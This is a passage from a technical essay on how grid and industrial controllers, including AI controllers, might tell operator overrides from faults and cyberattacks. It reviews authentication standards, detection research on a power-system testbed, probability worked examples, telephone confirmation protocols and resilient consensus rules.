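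There is still no settled way to do this for AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described a possible project at NIST, the US standards institute, and asked the public for advice. Their questions include how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, how to link its identity to a human's, how it can prove its authority for a specific action, and how it might convey the intent behind that action. Similar questions arise when a neighbouring controller has to assess an override.

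The paper is a draft and doesn't propose answers. It lists existing standards that might help, such as OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reported over 600 formal responses by the time of a conference session in November 2026, but the demonstration project was still only planned.

Its scope doesn't fit the breaker case well either. Booth and colleagues suggest using agents for office work, security analysis and software development, and give no example from OT. They also leave out external agents from untrusted sources for now, because an organisation has more control over its own agents. A neighbouring utility isn't exactly an untrusted source, but its AI controller is external, and trusting it completely would be risky.

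Even a perfect delegation can show only that an operator allowed an AI controller to switch a line. During an override, a person takes that authority back, so the neighbouring controller needs to detect that the delegation has ended.

### Notices that someone's access has changed

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), a standard from outside the power industry, deals with withdrawn authority. It defines messages that one organisation's login system can send to another when a user's access changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity, approved CAEP as a final specification in September 2025 (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*).

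There are messages for a revoked session, a changed or revoked credential, a change in a user's assessed risk and several other events. The sender can sign them, so the receiver can check where they came from. Each can include a field named initiating_entity, which must have one of four values:

| Value | What triggered the change |
|---|---|
| admin | An administrative action |
| user | An action by the end user |
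| policy | The evaluation of a policy |
| system | An assertion by a system or platform |

The difference between a session-revoked message marked "admin" and one marked "policy" closely resembles the distinction between a human override and an automatic one. If a manager at one of the French wastewater plants withdrew the AI's authorisation, "admin" would fit quite well, while "policy" would indicate that a rule had cut the AI off.

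But the field is optional, and it describes what changed the access, not who operated the equipment. The profile also covers "robotic users", so the value "user" doesn't guarantee that a human was involved, and the definition of "admin" doesn't rule out an administrator's script. As with the originator category, the sender fills in the value, so a signature can't show that it is true.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale give an example of a session-revoked message in which the initiating entity is "policy" and the reason is an access attempt from multiple regions. Such a policy might well have cut off Jim Mimlitz, the Illinois water district's contractor, when he logged in from his holiday in Russia. The message would have been accurate, since a policy had ended his session, but a reader could easily have taken it as confirmation of an attack.

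In the same example, the login system issues the message 168 seconds after it revokes the session. These are only sample values, but the format records both times, so a receiver can work out the delay. A delay of nearly three minutes would matter little for an office login but a great deal to a neighbouring controller deciding how to respond to an open breaker.

None of the profile's examples involves industrial equipment. Using it there could also conflict with CISA's advice that companies not connect their office and OT login systems directly, because intruders can use such links to cross from one to the other. A feed of revocation messages from the office would be such a link. A separate OT login system could send its own messages, but the company would have to run it.

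The mechanisms are at quite different stages:

| Mechanism | Status at the end of 2026 | Evidence of use in OT |
|---|---|---|
| DNP3 Secure Authentication v5 | In an inactive IEEE standard; revision in draft | Products exist, but companies often disable it |
| IEC 62351-6 (fast messages) | Published standard, 2020 | Older devices lack support |
| IEC 62351-8 (roles) | Published standard, second edition 2026 | Written for power systems; no figures on uptake |
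| NIST work on AI agents | Draft concept paper; project planned | None among its proposed uses |
| CAEP | Final specification, 2025 | None among its examples |

### Stolen keys and malicious insiders

An intruder who operates the master doesn't have to steal the session key, because the master uses it to authenticate the intruder's commands. If the Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 had used DNP3 Secure Authentication, their own control software would have answered every challenge correctly.

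The usual response is to make the master harder to reach. The agencies recommend that all remote users first log into a jump host, a specially protected computer that is the only way in. It should require multifactor authentication, such as a password and a physical token, and can record the whole session. The agencies also suggest granting special access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, so that a contractor's stolen password would work only during an agreed maintenance visit.

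These measures would stop many intruders, but the evidence of who logged in and how stays on the jump host. The breaker receives an ordinary command from the master, and the neighbouring controller receives even less information. CISA and its partners note that monitors inside the network don't usually detect abuse of remote access until the compromised machine starts sending malicious commands.

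Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. At Petro Rabigh, discovery took more than two months, and until then nothing would have prompted the login system to send a revocation message.

A malicious insider can pass every check, but narrow roles limit the harm, since someone with rights over three substations can't disconnect thirty. Version 5 of DNP3 Secure Authentication also sensibly let only a central authority add users or change their rights, so an insider could misuse existing rights but not gain new ones.

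Audit records can deter insiders and help investigators if they identify a person, but often they don't. The agencies accept that operators in some OT environments share privileged accounts, so the record may identify the control room's account but not who was using it. They recommend keeping such passwords in a secure vault, which makes it easier to change them when someone leaves and to move to individual accounts later. An operator who shares an account also has difficulty proving an honest override, because the log can't show that it was theirs.

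### Expired certificates

A genuine operator can fail authentication because a certificate has expired. Help Net Security reports that operators worried equipment would drop a critical safety message over an expired certificate, and that some considered ignoring expiry dates at first, then enforcing them more strictly as they gained confidence.

CISA and its partners prefer signing to full encryption partly for this reason. If a message is signed but readable, an expired certificate needn't stop operations. The receiver can read the command, see that the certificate has expired, and follow whatever rule the company has set. Ignoring expiry dates also carries a risk, since a key that someone copied years ago will keep working until the company revokes it.

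How much a failed check should count against a command depends on how often genuine commands fail. Let $h$ be the share of unexpected commands that are hostile, $s$ the share of hostile commands that pass the check because the attacker has a working key, and $e$ the share of genuine commands that fail it. Then

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)e}.$$

Suppose five of 1,000 unexpected commands are hostile, and three of those five attackers have a working key. The other two hostile commands fail the check. If 2% of genuine commands also fail, mostly because of expired certificates, about 20 more commands fail, and a command that fails has a 9% chance of being hostile. That is the break-even point from the earlier example, in which obeying an attacker is ten times as bad as resisting an operator. If the company renews its certificates on time and only 0.2%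 of genuine commands fail, the chance rises to 50%.

With these invented figures, about 0.3% of the commands that pass the check are hostile, compared with 0.5% of commands before it. The drop is small because most of the attackers had a working key. Authentication keeps out intruders without keys, so it can prevent many attacks yet provide little added assurance that the commands it accepts are legitimate.

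### Emergency access

Strict access control can lock out the person who needs to prevent an accident. CISA and its partners call emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommend that companies document procedures for it in advance. These may include "break-glass" accounts, which give wide access for a limited time in an emergency and are closely monitored and strictly audited. The agencies also want engineers and security staff to understand each other's work, especially where it affects emergency overrides, because new security controls are most likely to cause disruption there.

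Legitimate use of a break-glass account tends to look suspicious, because somebody logs in with a rarely used account, perhaps at night, and immediately makes large changes. An intruder who had found the password would look much the same. Monitoring helps the account's owner, who can ask around the control room within a minute, but a neighbouring controller sees only the changes unless the owner tells it that an emergency is under way.

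Some emergency actions don't involve an account. If the network is down or an intruder controls it, a technician may drive to the substation and open the breaker by hand, so there is no command to sign. Badge or door-camera records might show that a technician was in the building, but they are kept in another system, usually at another company. During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, a controller that treated every unauthenticated change as hostile would have accepted the attackers' commands and then resisted the crews who closed the breakers by hand.

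## Separating overrides, faults and attacks by combined evidence

No signal described so far can explain on its own why a neighbour's breaker opened. A residual gives the size of the deviation but not its cause, a command label may be wrong, and an intruder may have stolen the login. Researchers have therefore tried to combine several kinds of evidence, usually by training a classifier on both electrical measurements and computer logs.

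Much of this work uses data from one testbed, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which breakers open for several reasons. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* (2014) explains that the work is needed because power companies rely on operators to judge what caused a disturbance, and that judgement is less certain when an attacker is trying to deceive them.

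### A testbed with an opening breaker

The simulated grid has two generators and two power lines, with a breaker at each end of each line. A relay controls each breaker. Keshk, Moustafa and colleagues (2017) explain in *Privacy Preservation Intrusion Detection Technique for SCADA Systems* that the relay opens its breaker whenever the readings indicate a short circuit, and that it can't check whether the readings are genuine. Operators can also command a relay to open its breaker, a manual override they use for line maintenance.

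Four phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record voltages and currents many times a second on a shared clock, supply 29 values each. Another 12 values come from the logs of the control panel, the relays and Snort, a program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Intriago and Zhang (2022), in *Real-Time Power System Event Detection*, list the 37 scenarios:

| Type | Scenarios | What happens |
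|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 | The load changes smoothly |
| Line maintenance | 2 | The relays open a line on command |
| Short circuit | 6 | A line short-circuits at various points along its length |
| Malicious trip | 6 | An attacker commands a relay to open its breaker |
| Changed relay settings | 16 | An attacker stops a relay from responding to real faults and valid commands |
| False data | 6 | An attacker alters measurements to imitate a short circuit |

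Neither line maintenance nor a malicious trip causes the voltage dip that identifies a short circuit. If an operator and an attacker open the same breakers under the same load, the electrical measurements will be the same, because the current depends only on which breakers are open.

Measurements alone may not distinguish maintenance from an attack. A maintenance crew needs both ends of a line open, so a line open at only one end could suggest an attack, but an attacker can open both ends and operators sometimes have reasons to open just one. The logs are more promising, because an operator's command should appear in the control panel's log and Snort may have raised an alert about an attacker's command.

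### How the labels hide maintenance

The data come in three versions, with 37, three or two classes. The three-class version has "attack" (28 scenarios), "no event" (one) and "natural" (eight). The natural class consists of the six short circuits and the two maintenance scenarios, so a classifier could get a perfect score on this version without being able to tell maintenance from a short circuit. The two-class version puts everything except the attacks into one class.

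A classifier could also label every maintenance sample as an attack and still be about 94% accurate, provided it labelled everything else correctly. *A Sequential Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Cyber Attack Detection* (Farrukh and Khan, 2021) gives the approximate proportions of the six types, and maintenance makes up about one sample in 18.

### Results on all 37 scenarios

The 37-class version keeps maintenance separate, so it could show how well a classifier recognises an override. Intriago and Zhang report an average accuracy of 99.30% on this version, well above the earlier results they compare it with. Their classifier is a decision tree that retrains before each prediction on the recent samples closest to the new one in time and measured values.

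This result is much less impressive than it looks. After every guess, the classifier receives the correct answer, and the scenarios come one after another, so the next sample nearly always has the same label as the last. The 78,377 samples are divided into 15 sets of about 5,225. If each scenario forms one unbroken stretch, a program that ignored the measurements and simply repeated the last correct label would be wrong only when the scenario changed, about 37 times in each set. Its accuracy would be

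$$1 - \frac{37}{5225} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Intriago and Zhang don't report this comparison, so their score is hardly any evidence that the tree can recognise maintenance, or anything else, from the measurements. It would have to do that in a control room, because nobody there supplies the true cause right after each reading.

They also tried an attack that imitates a short circuit near one end of a line. When they switched the data from the real fault to the imitation, or the other way round, their classifier handled the change better than two rival classifiers, though it was again learning from the correct answers as it went along.

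Li, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Online Learning Algorithms*, shuffled the samples first, so the previous sample's label did not help with classifying the next one. They tested ten algorithms that also learn from one sample at a time, using the two-class version of the data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of other samples correctly passed, was between 45% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling probably isn't the whole explanation, since these algorithms can only draw a straight boundary between the classes and the tree is more flexible.

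Intriago and Zhang varied the amount of labelled data in an earlier paper, *Online Dictionary Learning Based Fault and Cyber Attack Detection for Power Systems* (2021). They measured performance with kappa, which is 0% for a classifier no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. On the 37 scenarios, kappa rose from 30% with the smallest share of labelled data to 86% with the largest. On the three-class version, it fell from 82% to 52% over the same range, and they do not explain why.

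Overrides are particularly hard to label. Someone who knows the grid can often recognise a short circuit in old recordings, but labelling an override means finding out who gave the command, perhaps years later and at another company.

Farrukh and Khan use one classifier to separate attacks from natural events, then a second to sort the attacks by type, with an accuracy of 95.44%. They do not sort the natural events further, so maintenance has no label of its own.

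Their score may also be too high. Farrukh and Khan generated artificial samples by interpolating between real ones, because some scenarios had nearly four times as many samples as others. They did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so an artificial test sample can be a blend of samples the classifier trained on. In a preliminary comparison, balancing the data raised accuracy from 86% to 94%, and some of that gain could come from this overlap between training and test data.

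Neither team reports how often its classifier recognised the two maintenance scenarios. This is the most important figure for overrides, and both teams could have calculated it from the dataset.

### Classifying without the logs

Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning*, removed the logs from their classifiers' inputs and found no loss of accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen if maintenance and malicious trips look the same electrically. Their best standard classifier, which combines many randomised decision trees, separated attacks from everything else with 93.0% accuracy on all 128 inputs, 93.1% without the 12 log values, and 93.0% without the logs or the four relay status flags. An automatic search then picked about 27 of the remaining 112 measurements, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

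Alihodžić and colleagues conclude that electrical measurements alone are enough to distinguish attacks from natural events. That may be true of the testbed as a whole, but it doesn't follow for overrides. By Farrukh and Khan's proportions, maintenance and malicious trips together make up only about a sixth of the samples. Most of the attacks involve changed relay settings or false data, which can leave electrical traces such as a short circuit that no breaker interrupts. An accuracy of 93.7% is also just below the 94% that a classifier could reach while mistaking every maintenance sample for an attack.

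Alihodžić and colleagues assigned individual samples to the training and test sets at random, which could also have helped the classifier. Samples from the same simulated event can end up in both sets, so the classifier may recognise the event by an incidental feature, such as the load at the time, without having learned anything about its cause. An early gas-pipeline dataset from the same university had a similar flaw. Its attacks ran at one gas pressure and normal operation at another, so a classifier could score well just by learning the pressure.

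Testing the classifier on simulated events excluded from its training data would remove this advantage. It would also better match real use, where the next override may come at a load or on a line that the data does not include.

### When attacks are rare

Attacks make up 71% of the samples. Li and colleagues point out that the testbed's creators chose this proportion, and that people usually expect attacks to be rare. The proportion strongly affects how likely an alarm is to indicate a real attack.

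Keshk and colleagues provide a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for this testbed. Their method groups similar samples together and then decides which groups are attacks. With all the inputs, it flagged 88.9% of the attack samples and 11.7% of the others. Let $h$ be the share of cases that are attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.889\,h}{0.889\,h + 0.117\,(1-h)}.$$

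When attacks make up 71% of cases, as in the testbed, an alarm is correct about 95% of the time. If only five in 1,000 unexplained deviations are attacks, the invented figure used earlier, an alarm is correct less than 4% of the time. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the laboratory rates would hold on a real grid, which nobody has shown.

An alarm from this detector is 7.6 times as likely during an attack as otherwise (0.889 divided by 0.117). One alarm is useful evidence, but it still leaves the probability of an attack below the 9% break-even point from the earlier example. Attacks would have to cause about 13 in 1,000 deviations before one alarm justified resisting the command.

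The false-alarm rate of 11.7% is also an average over normal operation, short circuits and maintenance. If the detector flagged only a few short circuits but half of all maintenance events, an alarm would be less than twice as likely under an attack as under a maintenance override. It would then hardly help an operator who had already ruled out a short circuit.

### Signs that separate faults from attacks

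Few plants seem to have any procedure for telling faults from attacks. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 people, including researchers at test facilities, security experts and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen had no measure for telling the two apart and hadn't come across an algorithm that was even close to robust. The sample is small and doesn't represent the whole industry, but it included people who work on the problem.

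The interviews also show that engineers usually deal with a fault while the process keeps running, by replacing a part or switching to a spare unit, whereas a suspected attack can shut the plant down for hours. Mistaking a fault for an attack can therefore lose the plant a lot of production. An attack mistaken for a fault may go unnoticed among the many routine repairs.

Ahmed and colleagues put pressure readings from a water-distribution testbed side by side. One showed an attack that caused a leak and the other a fault resembling a leak, and a statistical detector could not tell them apart. They suggest looking for other signs:

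- **Duration.** A fault is often sudden and brief, while an attacker may need a longer time to do serious damage.
- **Number of devices.** A fault tends to start in one device. An attacker may change a sensor and the equipment it monitors together, to hide what is happening.
- **Cause and effect.** If an inlet valve fails, the flow meter behind it also shows a change. If the flow meter fails, the valve is unaffected.
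- **Network traffic.** Someone who intercepts and alters a sensor's messages may leave traces on the network that a broken sensor would not.

Ahmed and colleagues make these proposals in an opinion paper and don't test them. Exceptions include a cut sensor wire, a fault that lasts until somebody repairs it.

Overrides are harder to identify because, like attacks, they are deliberate. The duration of a change and the number of devices it affects help to separate deliberate actions from accidents. But an operator who takes a line out of service for an afternoon makes a lasting change to several devices at once, which looks like an attack by both measures.

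### The direction of an unexplained push

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, have a more exact way to separate faults from attacks. Their idea is that an attacker who tampers with commands can push the system only in directions that its actuators (valves, motors and other devices that carry out commands) can push it. A fault can push it in other directions. They describe the system as

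$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, $u$ contains the commands available to the monitor and $\eta$ is an unexplained push. The matrix $B$ gives the effect of each actuator. An attack $\alpha$ on the commands produces $\eta = B\alpha$. A fault $f$ produces $\eta = Ef$. Engineers work out the matrix $E$ beforehand by studying how the equipment can fail.

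A filter estimates $\eta$ from the measurements. Roy and Dey then calculate how far the estimate is from the nearest push that an attack could cause and from the nearest push that a fault could cause:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\text{distance to attacks}) - (\text{distance to faults}).$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ is negative, the push is closer to an attack, and if it is positive, the push is closer to a fault.

In their simulated system, attacks push in the direction (3, 2) and faults in the direction (2, 5). Suppose the filter estimates a push of (3, 2). Its distance to the attack direction is 0 and its distance to the fault direction is about 2.0, so $\mathcal{M}$ is about −2.0. A push of (2, 5) would give about +3.1. A slight error from noise usually won't change the sign.

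Roy and Dey ran one simulation of a slowly growing fault and one of an attack that tried to force the system into a chosen state. The metric identified both correctly, except during the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, while the filter was settling. Roy and Dey assume that the measurements are honest and that a fault and an attack never happen together. Two simulations of a system with two variables can show that the method works as intended, but not how it would perform on a grid.

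The method also can't separate a fault from an attack when both push in the same direction. Roy and Dey discuss attackers who exploit this to imitate a fault. The same ambiguity can arise without an attacker, since a valve that sticks open has the same effect as a false command to open it.

An operator's override acts through the actuators too. If the monitor receives the operator's command, it includes the command in $u$ and no unexplained change remains. If it doesn't, the override appears in $\eta$ as a push in an attack direction, and $\mathcal{M}$ is negative. A neighbouring controller that used this test would treat every unannounced override as an attack. The metric is evidence of whether the change came through the actuators, but it can't show who was operating them.

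### Following a reading through the software

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements with records from inside the control software. The researchers, most of them at Pennsylvania State University, studied a program that manages small energy sources such as solar panels and batteries. The program receives readings from the equipment, does calculations and sends back commands.

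When something goes wrong, the method starts from the program variable that held the suspicious reading. It traces the code backwards to find where the reading came from and forwards to find which commands it affected. In one case, the trace produced a map with 57 steps, which the method cut to 41 by removing unimportant ones. An analyst then selects the part of the map that fits the incident.

The method compares the same reading in three records: the meter's own data, the network message that carried it and the program's log. It also checks whether each reading is unusual by past standards, and whether the values inside the program follow from one another as expected. Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases:

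| Case | Meter, message and log | Inside the program | Conclusion | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All agree on an abnormal reading | As expected | Fault | Fault |
| 2 | Message and log differ from the meter | As expected | False data | False data |
| 3 | All agree on a normal reading | Unexpected change | Memory corruption | Memory corruption |
| 4 | All agree on a somewhat unusual reading | Unexpected change | Memory corruption | Memory corruption |
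| 5 | Message and log differ from the meter | As expected | False data | Fault, with an altered message |

Memory corruption here means that an attacker overwrote values in the running program's memory. In case 2, the meter recorded 1,156,740 but the message and the log both contained 1,430,308, so somebody had changed the reading on its way to the program. Measurements alone couldn't have revealed this, because the false reading was only moderately unusual.

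Ahsan and colleagues included case 5 to show how the method can fail. The equipment was faulty, but an attacker had also altered the message slightly, from 1,972,302 to 1,896,739. The analyst correctly detected the tampering but wrongly blamed it for the failure, because the analyst was looking for a single cause when there were two. Roy and Dey assume that faults and attacks never occur together, but an attacker could easily exploit an existing fault.

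The researchers made up the events in the five cases to resemble real ones, and an analyst still has to choose the relevant path and draw the conclusion. There is no accuracy figure. The approach is promising mainly because the three records can conflict, which gives investigators evidence that more meter data could not provide.

None of the cases includes an override. If an operator opened a breaker by hand, the meter, the message and the log would all show the same unusual reading, and nothing inside the program would look wrong. This matches case 1, so an analyst following the patterns would probably diagnose a fault. Roy and Dey's metric would have classed the same unannounced override as an attack. Neither method has a category for overrides, so each classes an override as a fault or an attack, depending on which it resembles.

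This analysis needs the program's code and logs, captured network traffic and past records of normal operation, so a neighbouring company couldn't run it. The company that owns the software could run it and pass on the result. But if intruders commanded the equipment from that company's own consoles, as they did in Ukraine, the records might agree with each other as well as they do for an override.

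### Finding the manipulated device

Finding out who operated a device requires knowing which device to check, but many detectors raise one alarm for a whole plant. Attribution methods try to identify the device by ranking the sensors and actuators according to how much each contributed to the alarm.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested these methods on 156 manipulations, 67 from two water testbeds and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Their detectors predict each reading, and the simplest attribution method ranks devices by the size of the prediction error. Earlier research had reported that this method located eight out of ten attacks. In the larger test, the manipulated device ranked first in only 39% of the attacks detected by the best of five detectors, and in 8% of those detected by the worst. It was missing from the top ten at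 least a quarter of the time.

Timing was one reason. In one attack on a water testbed, the researchers falsified a chemical sensor, and the detector raised its alarm over 100 seconds later. By then the plant had reacted and many other readings had drifted, so the falsified sensor no longer stood out. Very early alarms also led to poor rankings, because the readings were still mostly normal. More elaborate attribution methods did better than the simple ranking when they used data from just after the attack began, but in practice nobody knows when an attack began. A weighted combination of methods did better than any single one.

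Fung and colleagues also found that the more elaborate methods did worst on actuators with a few fixed positions, such as a valve that is either open or closed. A circuit breaker is another example. A neighbour often doesn't need an attribution method to notice that a breaker has opened, but it might need one to notice a smaller change behind the boundary.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful an imperfect ranking would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave a list of five devices an average of 4.1 if it missed the right one 10% of the time, but only 1.6 if it missed it half the time. Some complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases". Seven people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers suggest that the accuracy in these tests would often be too low.

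Even a perfect ranking would not show the cause. It could correctly place breaker 14 at the top of the list whether a crew, a broken relay or an intruder had opened it. The ranking is useful because somebody can then check the right log and call the right control room.

### Adding evidence from people and records

Records of what operators usually do could help assess commands that look legitimate. Suppose maintenance on a line normally begins with an approved request, then a call to the neighbouring control room, then commands to the breakers at both ends. A single breaker command without the earlier steps would be unusual, even from a valid account. Such records are among the few kinds of evidence that might expose a malicious insider. But operators skip steps in an emergency, so an unusual sequence is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

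An invented example shows how different kinds of evidence add up. Out of 1,000 unexplained breaker openings, suppose that 600 are overrides, 395 are faults and 5 are attacks. The neighbour then learns three things in turn:

1. The voltage didn't dip before the breaker opened. This rules out all but 20 of the faults.
2. There is no work order for the line. Suppose this is true of 30% of overrides and of all the faults and attacks.
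3. The other control room says that nobody there opened the breaker. Suppose this happens in 2% of the remaining overrides, because of a misunderstanding, and in all the faults and attacks.

| After learning that | Overrides | Faults | Attacks | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 600 | 395 | 5 | 0.5% |
| The voltage didn't dip | 600 | 20 | 5 | 0.8% |
| There is no work order | 180 | 20 | 5 | 2.4% |
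| Nobody there opened it | 4 | 20 | 5 | 17% |

The voltage reading rules out most of the faults but doesn't help separate overrides from attacks. The work order and the telephone call, which are not electrical measurements, do help with that. After all three pieces of evidence, a fault such as a defective relay is still the most likely explanation, but the probability of an attack is now above the 9% break-even point.

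The calculation also depends on each piece of evidence adding new information. A classifier trained on PMU data has already used the voltage, so counting both its alarm and the missing voltage dip would count some of the same evidence twice. The work order and the call can also overlap if the person who answers the phone only checks the list of work orders and doesn't ask the other operators in the room.

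The telephone call does not help if a malicious insider opened the breaker and then answers the phone. The insider would confirm opening it, and the neighbour would reasonably conclude that it was an override.

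## Acting while the cause is still unknown

Looking for a work order and phoning the other control room take minutes, and the controller has to do something in the meantime. It can carry on as usual, hold its last safe setting, fall back to local control (using only its own meters and ignoring the neighbour's reports), or disconnect from the neighbour. It can also ask a person, but it still has to do one of these four things while it waits for an answer.

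### What each response does

| Response | If it was an override | If it was a fault | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | Supports the operator's change | Often harmless, but a broken meter can mislead the controller | May help the attacker |
| Hold the last safe setting | Harmless for a while, then gets in the operator's way | Gains time, if the setting still suits the conditions | Stops false data from triggering new commands, but leaves any overload in place |
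| Fall back to local control | Loses coordination with the operator's side | Works well if the neighbour's meter or data link has failed | Shuts out false reports, but not physical effects |
| Disconnect | Undermines the operator and may cut off customers | Can contain a spreading fault, but removes a path for power | Stops physical effects at the boundary, but may be what the attacker wanted |
| Ask a person | Settles the question if the right person answers | Shows that nobody gave a command | Exposes the attack, unless an impostor or insider answers |

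Some actions are right under all three causes. In the example with two parallel lines, the remaining line carries 600 megawatts and can take only 500. The controller has to move 100 megawatts off it whether a crew, a tree or an intruder opened the breaker. It should also avoid re-energising the open line, because people may be working on it. If nobody is, waiting just keeps the line out of service a little longer.

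Holding the last safe setting would fail here, because that setting was safe when each line carried 300 megawatts. It works better when a report is unusual but the physical flows haven't changed. Local control suits the same situation and can last longer, since the controller still responds to its own meters. It can also be routine. The French wastewater plants run on conventional automation whenever their AI system is off, which is much of the time.

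Disconnecting is the hardest response to undo. Suppose an area uses 1,000 megawatts and imports 300 of them from its neighbour. If it disconnects, its frequency will fall unless it replaces those 300 megawatts or cuts off customers within seconds. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, reports the view of John Strand, who owns a security company, that some old industrial systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

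The earlier comparison of obeying and resisting had only two options, and resisting became the better one once the probability of an attack passed 9%. A third option changes this a lot. Suppose, with invented costs, that carrying on costs 100 in an attack and nothing otherwise, that disconnecting costs 10 if there is no attack and nothing if there is one, and that local control costs 1 without an attack and 30 with one. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the expected costs are

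$$\text{carry on: } 100p, \qquad \text{local control: } 1 + 29p, \qquad \text{disconnect: } 10(1-p).$$

With these costs, the controller should carry on when $p$ is below about 1.4%, disconnect when it is above about 23%, and switch to local control in between. In the example of the unexplained breaker opening, the probability of an attack was 0.8% after the voltage reading, 2.4% after the search for a work order, and 17% after the other control room denied opening the breaker. The controller would therefore switch to local control when the search found no work order, and would stay there after the denial rather than disconnect.

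### Calling the other control room

Out-of-band confirmation means checking a command through a separate channel, usually the telephone. North American control rooms have a fixed pattern for spoken commands, set out in NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, also known as COM-002-4. NERC is the body that writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grid. The pattern has three parts:

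1. **Instruction.** One operator tells another what to do, such as "open breaker 14".
2. **Repetition.** The receiver repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word.
3. **Confirmation.** The first operator confirms that the repetition was correct, or gives the instruction again if it wasn't.

If the receiver heard "forty" instead of "fourteen", the repetition exposes the mistake before anyone touches a breaker. If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the first operator has to take an alternative action. FERC (2015), the US energy regulator, approved the standard with a "zero-tolerance" approach to skipping these steps in an emergency. The standard is partly a response to the investigation of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which recommended tighter emergency communication.

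The standard is meant to prevent misunderstandings. None of its three steps checks who is calling, and it sets no time limit. It also doesn't quite cover the call a puzzled neighbour needs to make. It applies to an "Operating Instruction", which NERC defines as a command to change or preserve the state of equipment, excluding discussions of general information. "Did you open breaker 14?" is a question, so the standard doesn't require anyone to repeat the answer. Control rooms could sensibly use the three steps for such questions anyway, since mishearing the answer could be just as harmful as mishearing a command.

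The three-part rule covers instructions from one person to another, so it would not cover a call from an AI controller either. The controller can alert its own operator, who then makes the call, but this adds another delay.

A companion standard, COM-001-2, covers the communication channel. According to FERC, it requires neighbouring transmission operators to have a way to talk to each other and a backup that uses different infrastructure. They must test the backup every month. This is a useful precaution because intruders in the Ukrainian attack flooded a company's call centre with calls.

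Utilities add their own rules. SnoPUD's *Communications*, from a public utility in Washington State, makes radio the main channel for switching and allows the telephone only when the radio isn't working at the job site. The utility records both channels. The recordings can later show who said what, but they don't help an operator who has to decide during the call.

### Whether a call is fast enough

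Suppose a phone call takes 90 seconds, including the time to find the right person. A controller that issues a command every second will issue 90 commands in that time, and a protective relay can react thousands of times faster than anyone can pick up a phone. The controller therefore has to choose its first response before the call ends, but it can use what the call reveals to decide whether to keep that response.

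How much this delay matters depends on the physical process. An overloaded power line usually takes minutes to heat up and sag, depending on the wind and the size of the overload, so there may well be time to call the other control room. Voltage can collapse much faster. In a large disturbance, the other control room may also be getting calls from a dozen neighbours and have no answer for any of them yet.

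One phone call would probably have prevented the false alarm at Curran-Gardner, where nobody was in a hurry. Out-of-band confirmation is easiest in cases like this. It is much harder during an emergency, when operators are most likely to override a controller without warning.

### Impersonated voices

NERC's *Cyber Intrusion Guide for System Operators* (2023) warns that operators may be targets of social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people into helping. Software that imitates voices makes this worse because a familiar voice is now weaker evidence of who is calling. Three-part communication doesn't protect against impostors, who can repeat and confirm an instruction as well as anyone, because it checks only that both people understood the same thing.

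An operator who dials a number from a protected list has some evidence about who answers, but one who receives an unexpected call has only the voice and the caller's claims. The sensible response to an unexpected call about a breaker behaving strangely is therefore to hang up and ring back on the listed number. An impostor could do harm by passing off an attack as maintenance or by persuading a neighbour that genuine maintenance is an attack.

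The person who answers may be a malicious insider, so the caller can also ask to speak to a second person in the other control room.

### A rule that discards extreme values

Some published control rules work without identifying the cause. They apply to groups of controllers that must agree on a number, such as a common voltage setting. In ordinary consensus, each controller repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values until they all agree. One false value can distort every average it enters.

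The best-known remedy is the weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) credits LeBlanc and colleagues with working out which networks the algorithm protects. In *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain that this family of algorithms is appealing because it needs little computation and only local information, so no controller has to know the whole network.

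The rule has one parameter, $F$, the number of misbehaving neighbours that each controller should be able to tolerate. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020), which applies it to drones, gives the steps. At each time step, every controller:

1. collects its neighbours' values and sorts them;
2. drops the $F$ largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$;
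3. drops the $F$ smallest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$;
4. takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

In symbols, controller $i$ updates its value $x_i$ by

$$x_i[k+1] = \sum_{j \in R_i[k]} w_{ij}\, x_j[k].$$

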